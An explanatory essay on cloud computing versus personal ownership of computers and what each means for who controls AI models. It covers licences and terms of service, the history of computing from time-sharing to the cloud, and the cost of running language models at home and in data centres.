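# Cloud Computing, Personal Ownership of Computers, and Control of AI

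## What does it mean to own or rent computing power?

Cloud computing means renting processing power, storage and software over a network from a company that owns the machines. The main alternative is personal ownership, in which people buy a computer, keep it at home or at work and run their own programs on it. The choice matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the most capable AI systems run almost entirely in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. A few companies own most of those chips, and everyone else uses the systems over a network. People can still download a weaker AI model and run it at home, in which case they control it themselves.

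Suppose two people want advice on the same private matter, such as a dispute with an employer. One has a desktop computer with a good graphics card and has downloaded a model from Gemma 4, a family of AI models that Google released in April 2026. The other opens ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in a browser.

The desktop owner's question stays on the desktop unless another program sends it elsewhere. Google advertised this kind of local, private use in *Gemma 4* (2026), its post announcing the release. The chatbot user's question goes to a data centre. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (May 2026 version), the company collects what users type and upload, monitors it for misuse and may train future models on it unless the user opts out. OpenAI may also give government authorities information about a user's conversations, for reasons that include a legal order and OpenAI's own finding, "in our sole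 discretion", that the user broke its terms.

Unlike the chatbot user, the desktop owner can change the model. By Google's count, outsiders have made more than 100,000 variants of the Gemma models. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user may not modify the service or try to discover how its models work. OpenAI can also raise the subscription price with 30 days' notice. It can suspend an account if the user breaches the terms, if the law requires it, or if it judges that the person's use could cause harm. It can discontinue the whole service if it gives notice and refunds any prepaid fees.

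Nobody has that kind of control over the desktop. Its owner pays for the hardware and electricity, and the model is free. Google published Gemma 4 under the *Apache License 2.0* (2004), reproduced by SPDX, which gives anyone who keeps to its conditions perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission to copy, alter and pass on the work. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the earlier Gemma models, are stricter. Under them, Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is violating the agreement, and it can require a person in breach to delete every copy. Google would probably have to go to court to enforce this against someone with the file on a private disk, and the file would keep working in the meantime.

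Still, the desktop is not the better choice for most people, because a chatbot user needs no graphics card, has nothing to install or maintain, and gets answers from a stronger model than a desktop can hold.

### The vocabulary

When the desktop owner presses Enter, a program splits the question into tokens, the units of text that a language model works with. Each token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The computer turns the tokens into numbers and combines these, layer after layer, with the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Running a trained model in this way, to produce answers or actions, is called inference.

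Training is the computation that produces a model's weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict each next token in a body of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a usable model. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of further training that adapts a finished model to some purpose, and an individual with decent equipment can often do it.

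Training and inference consist mostly of multiplications and additions, many of which can happen at the same time. An accelerator is a chip built for this parallel arithmetic. The best known are the GPU, which Nvidia and others first developed for video-game graphics, and Google's TPU. An accelerator also needs fast memory to hold the weights. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion weights, which take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than an ordinary home graphics card can hold, so the desktop owner is probably running a smaller Gemma 4 model or a compressed copy.

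Compute is short for computing power, and here it means mainly the chips and memory that train and run AI. Chips differ in speed, so just counting them is misleading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

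Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Gemma 4. The weights of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay with the developer or a company that hosts the model, and other people can use these models only as a service. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough compute can run it, which is why much of the argument over control of AI is about who gets a copy of the weights.

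The standard definition of the cloud comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes it as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that a customer can take up and give back with little effort. The provider serves many customers from the same machines and meters each one's use, and customers generally don't know exactly where those machines are. A thin client is a device that mainly displays results and sends input while another computer does the work. The idea goes back to the terminals of early shared computers, and a modern phone with a chatbot open is also a thin client, however fast its processor. Hyperscalers are the largest data-centre owners. Epoch AI uses the word for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and notes that some people add Oracle.

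### Four layers of control

With AI, it is more useful to ask about four things separately than to ask only whether a person owns a computer.

- **The hardware.** Whoever has the chips can unplug them, sell them or give the capacity to someone else.
- **The system software.** This is the operating system and the lower-level code that starts it. Control of it determines which programs can run on the chips, and often who can watch them running.
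- **The weights.** A person with a copy can examine the model, alter it and move it to another machine.
- **The terms of service.** These are the conditions on which a company lets others use whatever it controls. They bite hardest when the company can enforce them by cutting people off.

The person running Gemma 4 on a desktop has nearly all of this, except for some code inside the chips that only their manufacturers can change. The chatbot user owns a screen and a keyboard, while other companies own every layer of the AI system. The arrangements in between are more instructive because the layers are divided between the user and other companies.

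A person who buys a locked phone owns the hardware outright and may resell or destroy it, but the maker still controls much of what the phone does. On many phones, a check at start-up rejects any operating system without the maker's cryptographic signature, and the maker may also decide which apps the phone will accept. The buyer of such a phone can run an open-weight model inside an app that the maker permits, but may be unable to replace the assistant built into the system or find out how it works. An update can also change that assistant overnight.

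Someone who rents an accelerator can still control the model running on it if the model's weights are open. Mell and Grance distinguish several kinds of cloud service by what the customer controls. In "software as a service", which includes chatbots, the customer controls little beyond a few personal settings. In "infrastructure as a service", the customer rents computing capacity and chooses the operating system, storage and programs, while the provider controls the underlying hardware. A person who rents a GPU this way and runs Gemma 4 on it can inspect the model, retrain it and keep today's version for as long as they like, none of which a ChatGPT subscriber can do.

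The privacy of a rented machine depends partly on contract and partly on engineering. In its June 2026 customer agreement, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises not to look at or use a customer's content except as needed to run the service or obey the law. AWS also makes the stronger technical claim that its servers have no mechanism for any employee to log in and read the memory of a customer's machine, and that the same protection covers data customers send to a GPU or another accelerator. These are a seller's statements about its own product, but customers can check some of them through attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. Confidential computing is the general name for hardware that hides data from the machine's owner during processing and can prove which program is running.

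Under the contract terms, a cloud customer's access is no more secure than a chatbot user's, and in one respect it is less secure. OpenAI's consumer terms list the grounds on which the company may close an individual account. AWS may end its agreement with a customer for any reason with 30 days' notice, raise its fees on the same notice, and suspend the service immediately if it reasonably concludes that the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose AWS to liability. But the model's weights are a file, so a cloud customer who has kept a copy can leave, rent from another provider the next day, and run the same model there.

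Businesses commonly use closed models through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Here too, customers can have assurances about privacy without comparable assurances that a model will remain available. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company has not trained its models on API customers' data since March 2023 unless they opt in, though its logs for detecting abuse may contain their prompts and the responses. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither once it has processed a request, which is considerably better than the consumer default. The models themselves can be withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company notified developers on 8 May 2026 that it would shut down two versions of GPT-5 on 10 August, about three months later.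 Customers who have paid to fine-tune a model also lose their version when OpenAI retires the base model underneath it, on a date the company chooses.

The table sets out who can do what in five common arrangements. "Inspect" means examining the model's weights and the software around them.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | Who can inspect it | Who can modify it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
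| Own machine, open weights | The owner, and anyone the owner lets in | The owner | The owner | Nobody from a distance; under some licences the developer could sue |
| Own locked device | The buyer, within the maker's rules | The maker; the buyer only for open weights obtained separately | The maker; the buyer can change settings and add permitted apps | The maker, for apps and built-in features; the buyer keeps the hardware |
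| Rented accelerator, open weights | The customer, while the rental lasts | The customer, except for the provider's underlying system | The customer | The cloud provider, for the machine; the customer can keep the weights |
| Closed model through an API | Customers whom the developer or host accepts | The developer | The developer; customers can fine-tune where the developer offers it | The developer or host, by closing an account or retiring the model |
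| Consumer chatbot | Account holders who accept the terms | The developer | The developer; users can change settings | The developer |

The table leaves out quality and cost, and the bottom rows usually do better than the top one on both. It also shows the arrangements separately, though people tend to combine them. For example, a person may run a small model at home for private letters and pay for a chatbot for everything else.

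### Using, running and building

Some people say that AI is becoming available to everyone, while others say that a few companies control it. Both can be right, because they often have different abilities in mind.

Using AI, which means getting answers or work from it, requires only a cheap phone, a connection and a provider's permission, and hundreds of millions of people have all three. Running AI independently means holding the weights and controlling enough hardware and system software that no outsider's later decision can stop the model from working. Someone who runs a model on their own desktop meets this standard. Someone who runs it on a rented accelerator comes close, since the provider can interrupt the work but can't take the model away. Building AI means training a new model, which at the frontier requires far more compute than running one, along with data and people who know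 how to do it.

If every provider withdrew its services tomorrow, the chatbot user would have no model to use. The desktop owner could still run and fine-tune the same model, but would have no practical way to make a much better one. Only the builders with enough compute of their own could do that. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the compute they use to train and run their models, and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

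Downloading a model's weights lets a person run the model on their own computer, but it doesn't give them the compute to train a new one. Gemma 4 will work on a desktop for as long as the hardware lasts. To get a successor, the desktop's owner has to wait for someone with far more compute to decide to train one and publish the weights.

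## Why did computing become personal and then return to data centres?

Most people used somebody else's computer long before they owned one. In the 1950s a computer filled a room and cost more than almost any private buyer could afford. Programmers handed decks of punched cards to an operator, who ran them one after another. This system, called batch processing, kept the machine busy, but programmers had to wait hours or days for their results.

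### The computer utility

Programmers would have worked faster with a computer to themselves, but the computer would have sat idle while they read, thought and typed. Time-sharing fills that idle time with other people's work. The computer gives each user a tiny slice of processing time in turn, and returns to each so quickly that nobody notices the others. John McCarthy, a computer scientist then at MIT, proposed such a system in a 1959 memo, and by November 1961 his colleague Fernando Corbató had a prototype working. Dartmouth College's system in 1972 shows how little processing time most users needed. About three-quarters of them stayed at a terminal for half an hour or less, and in that time they used under four seconds of computing.

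Even sharing a computer was expensive. According to *Fifty years of seconds* (2011), a blog post about a lecture McCarthy gave at MIT in 1961, a large computer with about a hundred terminals would have cost about $6 million, or roughly $60,000 a terminal. McCarthy nevertheless suggested that year that computing might one day be a public utility like the telephone system, in which each subscriber would "pay only for the capacity he actually uses" (quoted in Garfinkel, *The Cloud Imperative*, 2011).

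Companies called service bureaus were soon selling time-sharing. A customer rented a terminal, dialled in over a telephone line, and paid for the hours connected, the seconds of processor time and the amount of data stored, much as a cloud customer does now. A 1973 trade guide listed 125 of these services.

Many people expected nearly everyone to compute this way. Douglas Parkhill, a Canadian technologist, wrote a book about the idea, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966). According to the summary in History of Information, he compared computing with the electricity industry, foresaw a supply that would seem infinite to the user, and considered public, private, government and community forms of the utility. Infostory's *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016) quotes Drucker, the management writer, predicting that in 20 years a typical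 large company would be about as likely to have its own computer as its own steam-generating plant.

The people who built these systems also worried about who would control them. In *Some Thoughts About the Social Implications of Accessible Computing*, a 1965 conference paper, David and Fano imagined a community computer that recorded every significant action of the people it served. They asked whether its custodians could resist pressure from government agencies and powerful individuals, and whether society could trust the custodians themselves "with so much power". Their partial answer was to leave personal files decentralised and merge only impersonal data at the centre.

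McCarthy was more relaxed, because he expected competition. *The Home Information Terminal* (McCarthy, 1971) described households reading, shopping and filing their papers through a screen connected to a time-shared computer. He argued that time-sharing was not a natural monopoly, since bureaus across the United States could compete for the same customer by telephone line. The main threat he saw was "the exclusive possession of proprietary programs or files". He therefore wanted programs and computers to have separate owners, so that a program's owner could offer it on several machines. A closed AI model that only one company hosts is close to what he feared.

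### Grosch's law

There was also a respectable economic argument that computers ought to be big and shared. It rested on a rule of thumb from Herbert Grosch, an early computing specialist, which Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, gives as a formula:

computing power = *k* × (system cost)²

Here *k* depends on the technology of the day. Twice the money buys four times the power, so each calculation costs half as much. By the same rule, making a calculation ten times cheaper requires a machine a hundred times as fast, as Grosch wrote in a 1953 paper that Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reproduces.

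To see why this favoured sharing, suppose ten firms have $100,000 each. They can buy ten small computers, or pool their money and buy one that costs ten times as much and has a hundred times the power. Each firm's tenth of the big machine then has the power of ten small ones. The firms could lose much of that advantage to telephone lines and the overhead of sharing and still get more computing for their money than by buying separately.

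The evidence was decent for its time. Kenneth Knight, who compared the cost and performance of computers year by year in the 1960s, found exponents higher than Grosch's 2, by Selwyn's account about 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work. Selwyn studied 1,039 computer installations in the US government, and on his fitted curve, doubling the hardware rent raised total operating costs by only about 70%. But Shape of Code points out that Knight's data come close to Grosch's law only when all the years share a single model, and that individual years don't fit it well. These studies also used prices, and a manufacturer that believed in Grosch's law could have set its prices to match, a problem Selwyn noted but thought minor.

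Most computers in use were nevertheless fairly small, and Selwyn wanted to know why. One reason was the expense of rewriting programs for a different machine. Firms also wanted control over their computing, because they doubted that an outside supplier would keep their data secure and wanted to be able to put their own urgent jobs first. They liked the prestige of having a computer, and it was a small enough part of total expenses that many saw no reason to share one with other firms, some of which might be competitors.

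### The microprocessor

Grosch's law applied to large and small computers built from broadly similar technology. The microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, arrived in 1971 and made that comparison invalid. A mainframe, the large central computer of a company or university, needed many chips and elaborate packaging and cooling. Its maker also had to recover the design cost from a modest number of sales, while a chip maker could spread the design cost of a microprocessor over millions of copies. Putting the circuits on one chip also made them faster and cheaper to run with each generation.

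Early personal computers such as the Altair 8800, a kit that hobbyists assembled in 1975, were far less powerful than mainframes. But the Apple II of 1977 and the IBM PC of 1981 were useful enough for writing and accounts to sell in large numbers. By the end of the 1980s, microprocessors had largely caught up in speed. Intel's i486 could do about 20 times the work of the VAX minicomputer that the industry used as a benchmark, and cost $950 when bought by the thousand, according to figures collected by the National Academies. *In an Age When Tiny Is All, Big Computers Are Hurting*, a newspaper report of April 1989, described buyers choosing between desktop machines that cost thousands of dollars and mainframes that cost millions but ran at essentially the same speed. The chairman of IBM told the reporter that he was not comfortable with predictions that microprocessors would take over the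 market for larger computers, but within a few years they had taken most of it.

Economists of computing noticed the change while it was still under way. In 1985 Phillip Ein-Dor concluded in *Grosch's law re-revisited* that the law still seemed to hold among computers of a similar class but not between classes, so a bigger mainframe might be better value than a smaller one while both were worse value than a microcomputer. Haim Mendelson went further in *Economies of scale in computing* and found constant returns to scale, which means that twice the money bought twice the power. The ten firms in the example would then gain nothing by pooling their money, so each may as well keep its own computer and save the cost of the connection.

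Grosch did not accept this. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, a column for the German trade paper Computerwoche, he complained that a $5,000 desktop computer runs out of numbers to process in less than a second. He argued that once you add the disks, memory, printers and software needed for a working system, "Grosch's Law is back in the saddle". He was wrong about hardware prices, as disks and printers kept getting cheaper too. His point that a working system needs more than a processor was stronger, and it applied again in another form when computing moved to the cloud.

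Time-sharing lost its main purpose once processors were cheap enough to leave idle. By 1987, when Drucker's 20 years ended, large companies had computers on desks throughout their buildings.

Some people had wanted personal computing for reasons other than cost. In 1972 Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox, published a design for a portable computer called the DynaBook. *The return of the mainframes* (2015) recounts his example of two children who use theirs to build a simulation and play it as a game, and links it to a hope that everyone would have computing power they owned and controlled. Ted Nelson was angrier in his self-published *Computer Lib* (1974). He told ordinary readers that they had to understand computers, and accused the profession of hiding behind jargon to keep everyone else dependent on it. He was less concerned with who owned the hardware, and in the same decade he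 was planning Xanadu, a vast library of linked documents that people would reach as a shared utility.

### A rule for where computing happens

Oxford Internet Institute's *Understanding the Causes of the Reverse Personal Computing Revolution*, the description of a research project that began in 2024, offers one explanation for the move out to personal computers and the move back to data centres. People compute locally when that costs less than computing centrally and paying for the connection. In symbols, with *L* for the cost of local computation, *C* for central computation and *N* for the network:

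compute locally if *L* < *C* + *N*

If an office worker's own computer costs $50 a month and a share of a central one costs $20, the employer should pay at most the $30 difference for the connection. The figures below are invented to show how the cheaper option can change.

| Situation | Own computer | Central share | Connection | Central total | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive connection | $50 | $20 | $60 | $80 | Own |
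| Cheap connection | $50 | $20 | $5 | $25 | Central |
| Cheap connection, cheap computers | $5 | $2 | $5 | $7 | Own |

In the last row, the connection costs the same as before and central computing is still less than half the price of local computing, but the difference has shrunk to $3, which is now less than the connection costs. Under this rule, falling computer prices favour the desktop and falling network prices favour the data centre, so the outcome depends on which fall faster.

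The rule fits the first half of the history well. *The Coming Computer Utility* (Baran, 1967) observed that computation was getting cheaper so fast that communication had become the overriding limit on sharing a machine. *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (Baran, 1968) reported that communications made up more than half of the system cost in some planned utilities. McCarthy's home terminal had the same problem. A display that worked over a telephone line cost about $10,000, and an ordinary line, at 1,200 bits a second, took 20 seconds to send one typed page. The microprocessor then cut *L* while *N* stayed high.

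The Oxford Internet Institute attributes the return to data centres to cheaper connections, brought by fibre-optic cables and later 5G, and to more expensive computing, brought by chip shortages, energy prices and climate concerns. The evidence supports the claim that connecting became cheaper. *Distributed Computing Economics* (Gray, 2003) put the price of sending ten bytes over a network at about the same as that of 100,000 processor instructions. Sending work to a distant computer, even a free one, therefore saved money only when the work needed more than 10,000 instructions for each byte sent. Gray, who worked at Microsoft, wrote that the company paid about a dollar a gigabyte for traffic at the time. Coding Horror's *The Economics of Bandwidth* later found Amazon charging 20 cents a gigabyte, which would lower the threshold to 2,000 instructions a byte if computing prices had stayed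 the same.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing* reports that the wholesale price of internet capacity fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to $0.02 in 2017. The 2017 figure looks suspiciously low, but even a price of $1 would mean that the price had fallen by a factor of more than a thousand. Households also usually pay a flat monthly fee for broadband, so using one more web service adds almost nothing to the bill, and *N* is close to zero.

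The other half of the explanation, that computing costs rose, has weaker support. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly once they accounted for new types of chip and cloud services, although the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. Shortages may explain some recent decisions to rent, but the move to web services was well under way before that slowdown began. The rule can hold without rising computing costs if connection costs fell faster than the cost gap between local and central computing did.

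### The network computer and the web

The industry's first big attempt to reverse the shift to personal computers failed. In 1995 Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, began promoting the "network computer", a machine without a hard disk that would fetch its programs and files from a server. Oracle, Sun and IBM backed it, with a target price of about $500. It was supposed to save companies money because technicians could maintain the software in one place instead of visiting every desk.

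A home modem of the late 1990s took more than two minutes to download a megabyte. PC makers were soon selling complete computers for under $1,000. For a few hundred dollars more than a machine that depended on the network, buyers got one that ran their existing software and worked without a connection.

Web applications succeeded a few years later without requiring anyone to give up a PC. People already had a browser, and services such as Hotmail, Gmail and Flickr gave them access to mail and photographs on a company's servers. In a 2009 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, *What Economic Forces Drive Cloud Computing?*, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten challenged the standard explanation for this shift, which was that servers were becoming cheaper relative to personal computers.

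Felten argued that the cloud might well use more resources than the desktop. A web service often keeps the same data on the server and the user's machine, repeats some of the computation on both, and runs programs inside a browser, which is less efficient than running them directly. But it reduces the work of management, such as installing the right version of each program, backing up the data and updating the spam filter. As hardware gets cheaper, this work becomes a larger share of total cost, and a team of experts at the server can do it for many users at once.

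Suppose that local computing for one worker costs $10 a month in equipment and $40 in the time someone spends managing it. An online service costs $15 in equipment and network charges, because of the duplication, but only $5 in management time. Local computing is cheaper if only equipment and network charges are counted, but once labour is included, it costs $50 a month and the online service costs $20.

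The Oxford Internet Institute's rule can account for this if *L* and *C* include the cost of looking after the machines, but then the explanation changes. The connection has to be cheap enough, and once it is, most of the saving comes from not having to administer your own machines. The failure of the network computer supports this view, because it already offered the management savings in 1996, and they weren't enough while connections were slow. Grosch's complaint about the desktop box was about the same kind of cost, since the chip was cheap but making it useful was expensive.

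Some of Felten's readers thought he was still too focused on cost. One wrote from a university that central storage was vastly more expensive than giving students free memory sticks, because the university had to back it up and maintain it. Others said they used online mail because they had several computers, or Flickr because they wanted other people to see their photographs. This limits any cost comparison, because a photograph on a disk at home is a different product from one that relatives can open from anywhere. The second requires a computer that is always connected, which most people did not want to run.

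Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, thought users of cloud services were giving up too much. In his 2010 essay *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* he objected to doing one's own computing with a program on someone else's server. Users of such a program don't even have a copy of it, whereas users of ordinary proprietary software do, even if they can't read or change its source code. The server's operator can change how the program works at any moment, and receives users' data as a normal part of the service, without needing spyware. His remedy was to run your own copy of a free program on a machine you control. He made an exception for services whose purpose is communication or publishing, since nobody can do those alone.

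Stallman's description was accurate, but his advice had the drawback Felten identified. Someone who runs their own mail server controls it but also has to handle the backups, updates and spam.

### Renting servers, and carrying a computer everywhere

In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage by the gigabyte and servers by the hour. A new company could now rent a hundred servers for an afternoon instead of guessing how many it would need and buying them in advance. The Technology Policy Institute describes this as turning a fixed cost into a marginal one, meaning a cost that rises with use. According to the price indices it cites, cloud processing prices fell by about half between 2009 and 2016, and storage prices fell by 70 to 80%.

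Cloud providers shared computers among customers much as time-sharing had. Software divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, so one customer's work can fill the time that another leaves idle. Customers also went back to paying for the computing they used, whereas a person who owns a computer can run an inefficient program all night for the price of the electricity. The Technology Policy Institute describes a user of Google's BigQuery, a service for searching large datasets, whose program cost more than $4,000 to run. A more careful version run on a sample of the data would have cost a few dollars.

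Smartphones gave people another personal computer, but also another reason to keep their data on servers. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* compares the 2007 iPhone with a portable computer of 1982 that weighed 100 times as much, cost about ten times as much after inflation and ran at about a hundredth of the clock speed. But a person with a phone, a laptop and an office PC wants the same messages and files on all of them, and a server is the obvious place to keep the master copy. In a Pew Research Center survey about what computing would be like in 2020, one respondent said that for consumers "the cloud revolution has already happened".

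The phone also changed what it meant to own a computer. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had warned about this in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He called the PC "generative" because anybody could write a program for it and anybody else could run that program without asking the manufacturer. He contrasted it with "tethered" appliances, which stay connected to their makers, who can alter them after the sale. A government that wanted to change what people's devices did could then pressure the maker.

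In July 2009, for example, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindle e-readers after a dispute over the rights, and refunded the price. Amazon could do this even though the customers owned their Kindles and had the files on them. Zittrain used the case that month in the newspaper article that prompted Felten's post.

Cloud-hosted desktops then moved the PC itself into the data centre. Amazon announced WorkSpaces in 2013, and Microsoft launched Windows 365 in 2021. With both services, the operating system and programs run in a data centre, where the files are also stored, and workers see a picture of the desktop on whatever device they are using. In 2025 Microsoft began selling a $349 thin client for these desktops. It closely resembles Ellison's network computer, but it has a fast connection and there are another 30 years of software to manage. The main customers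 are employers, who benefit a lot from being able to fix, restrict or shut off a desktop from one place.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, spread through browsers and apps on devices that people already had. Its users had no local version to give up, because the strongest models were too big to run on personal devices.

### Is it a pendulum?

People in computing often describe this history as a pendulum swinging between central and personal machines. Some of the history has repeated. Providers once again fill one customer's idle time with another customer's work, users pay by the hour, and critics ask David and Fano's question about the custodians. The network computer also returned in nearly its original form.

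The image is misleading because people never gave up their own computing power. A terminal of 1970 was of little use without its mainframe, but a laptop of 2015 could edit video, play games and store a lifetime of letters with the network switched off. Early in the cloud era, Lorcan Dempsey, who writes about libraries and technology, wrote in *Concentration and diffusion again* that computing capacity was spreading into phones and game consoles while also accumulating in the data centres behind the big online services.

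The return to data centres mostly involved the master copy of people's data, software maintenance, and the control that came with both. Home hardware kept improving, often so that it could display services run by others more smoothly.

The economics of central computing also changed. According to Grosch's law, a larger computer gave more power per dollar. Modern data centres use the same general kind of microprocessor as personal computers, and according to Shape of Code, their economies of scale come from bulk discounts and from spreading fixed costs over many systems. These advantages favour large owners more than large computers. Dempsey's post quotes an estimate by Microsoft's head of research that Microsoft, Google, Yahoo and Amazon were buying about 20% of the world's servers before renting them out had become a big business. McCarthy, by contrast, had expected bureaus all over the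 country to compete.

Nothing in this history guarantees that computing will become personal again. The personal computer succeeded when a cheap chip could do the jobs that people had been renting a mainframe to do, and a given job will need a similar change before it can return to people's own machines. Cheap hardware has been able to handle email for a long time, and people who leave their mail with Google do it for convenience. It cannot yet run frontier AI models.

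## Why is AI cheaper to run in a data centre?

An accelerator in a data centre does the same work as a graphics card at home when it runs a language model, but each answer costs far less, mostly because many people share the chip. A shared chip can answer dozens of people at once for little more than the cost of answering one, and it is idle for fewer hours.

### One token at a time

A chip processes a question quickly because it can handle all the question's tokens together. Generating the answer takes longer because the chip has to run the model again for each new token. The model's weights are much too large for the small, fast memory beside the chip's arithmetic circuits, so the chip reads them from its main memory every time.

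Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a second that a chip can read from its memory, therefore limits how fast one person can get an answer:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

People who run models at home usually quantise them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, though this lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) gives a bandwidth of up to 1,800 gigabytes a second for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top home graphics card. The card can therefore read the whole model about 112 times a second. Each token requires one read, so one user gets at most about 112 tokens a second.

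The same calculation works for other machines. The bandwidths of the other three come from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI on personal computers.

| Machine | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Mac Studio with M4 Max chip | 546 | 34 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (home) | 1,800 | 112 |
| Nvidia H200 (data centre) | 4,800 | 300 |
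| Nvidia B200 (data centre) | 8,000 | 500 |

Real speeds are lower than the formula's ceiling. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) gives a ceiling of 316 short texts a second for a small model on an older home card, the RTX 3090, and a measured peak of 200, or about 63%. At the same ratio, the RTX 5090 in the example would produce roughly 70 tokens a second, which is still faster than anyone reads.

The formula counts only the weights that a token uses. In a mixture of experts, a common design for large models, each token uses only part of the weights. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion weights but uses fewer than 20 billion for each token, so it runs much faster than a conventional model of the same size. The machine still needs enough memory to hold all 120 billion.

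### Serving many people at once

When a chip serves only one user, its arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time. In the example, reading the weights takes 8.9 milliseconds per token. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 64 billion in all. If the card can do 400 trillion operations a second, a round number assumed here, the arithmetic takes 0.16 milliseconds, and the circuits are idle for lack of data more than 98% of the time.

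Batching uses that waiting time. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to many users' requests before reading the next. With 50 users, the arithmetic takes 8 milliseconds, which is still less than the reading time. Each user therefore still gets 112 tokens a second, and the card's total output rises to about 5,600.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from Epoch AI, gives the general rule. For short conversations on a single chip:

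time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × users ÷ operations per second)

With these numbers, the two times are equal at about 56 users. Beyond that, each additional user slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

This simplified arithmetic leaves out the conversations themselves. The chip stores intermediate results for every token in a user's context, which includes the question, any attached documents and the answer so far. It has to read these results, as well as the weights, to produce each new token. If the results take a quarter of a megabyte per token, an RTX 5090 serving 50 users has room for about 1,300 tokens each, or a couple of pages, because the weights leave only 16 of its 32 gigabytes free. A B200, with 192 gigabytes, has room for about 14,000 tokens each. Chips, especially home cards, often run out of memory before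 they reach the limit of their computing power.

In tests, batching has produced large gains, though smaller than the ideal. Knoop and Holtmann ran an 8-billion-weight model on an RTX 5090 with contexts of about 2,000 tokens. Going from 16 simultaneous requests to 64 raised total output from 889 to 1,683 tokens a second, while each user's speed fell from 57 tokens a second to 28. On the B200, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 queries together instead of one at a time cut the energy for each answer from 6,449 joules to 548. The chip drew about three and a half times as much power, which implies that it produced about 40 times as many answers a second.

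A data centre can also divide one model among several chips, which read their shares of the weights at the same time. Erdil shows that this speeds up the answer for each user until the time spent passing results between chips outweighs the gain. Home cards reach that point quickly. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, adding a second RTX 5090 raised output by 29% on prompts of 8,000 tokens but lowered it from 1,683 tokens a second to 1,492 on the 2,000-token workload.

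### What a million tokens costs

One person seldom has 50 questions to ask at once, or enough questions to keep a computer busy all day. A computer used for one hour a day is idle about 96% of the time, and its owner has paid for the idle hours too. A data centre can use this spare capacity to answer requests from other people, many of them in other time zones.

*The Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes a standard way to cost an accelerator: add up depreciation, power and maintenance for each hour. Dividing by the tokens it produces in that hour gives a price per token. The comparison below does this for the 32-billion-weight model, on these assumptions:

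- **Speed.** Both chips reach a little over 60% of their ceiling for one user, which is 70 tokens a second for the RTX 5090 and 310 for the data-centre chip.
- **Home machine.** The card costs $2,000, Knoop and Holtmann's price from January 2026, and lasts three years. The computer draws 400 watts while it works, and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. The rest of the computer is free, and so is the owner's time.
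- **Data centre.** The chip is one of eight Nvidia B300s in a server and reads memory as fast as a B200. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of such a server at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance, which comes to about $2.85 an hour for each chip.
- **Sharing.** Fifty simultaneous users raise total output 30 times, somewhat less than the B200 test would suggest. A shared machine is busy 60% of the time.

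| Pattern of use | Home card, per million tokens | Data-centre chip, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one hour a day | $7.50 | $61 |
| One user, all day | $0.54 | $2.55 |
| Fifty users, 60% of the time | $0.02 | $0.14 |

The realistic comparison is between the top left figure, $7.50 for the home machine, and the bottom right one, 14 cents for the data centre, which is about 50 times cheaper. An hour of continuous output is about 190,000 words, far more than anyone reads in a day, so a person who only chats would use the home machine less and pay more per token. Someone running an AI agent on a long task might use it more and pay less per token.

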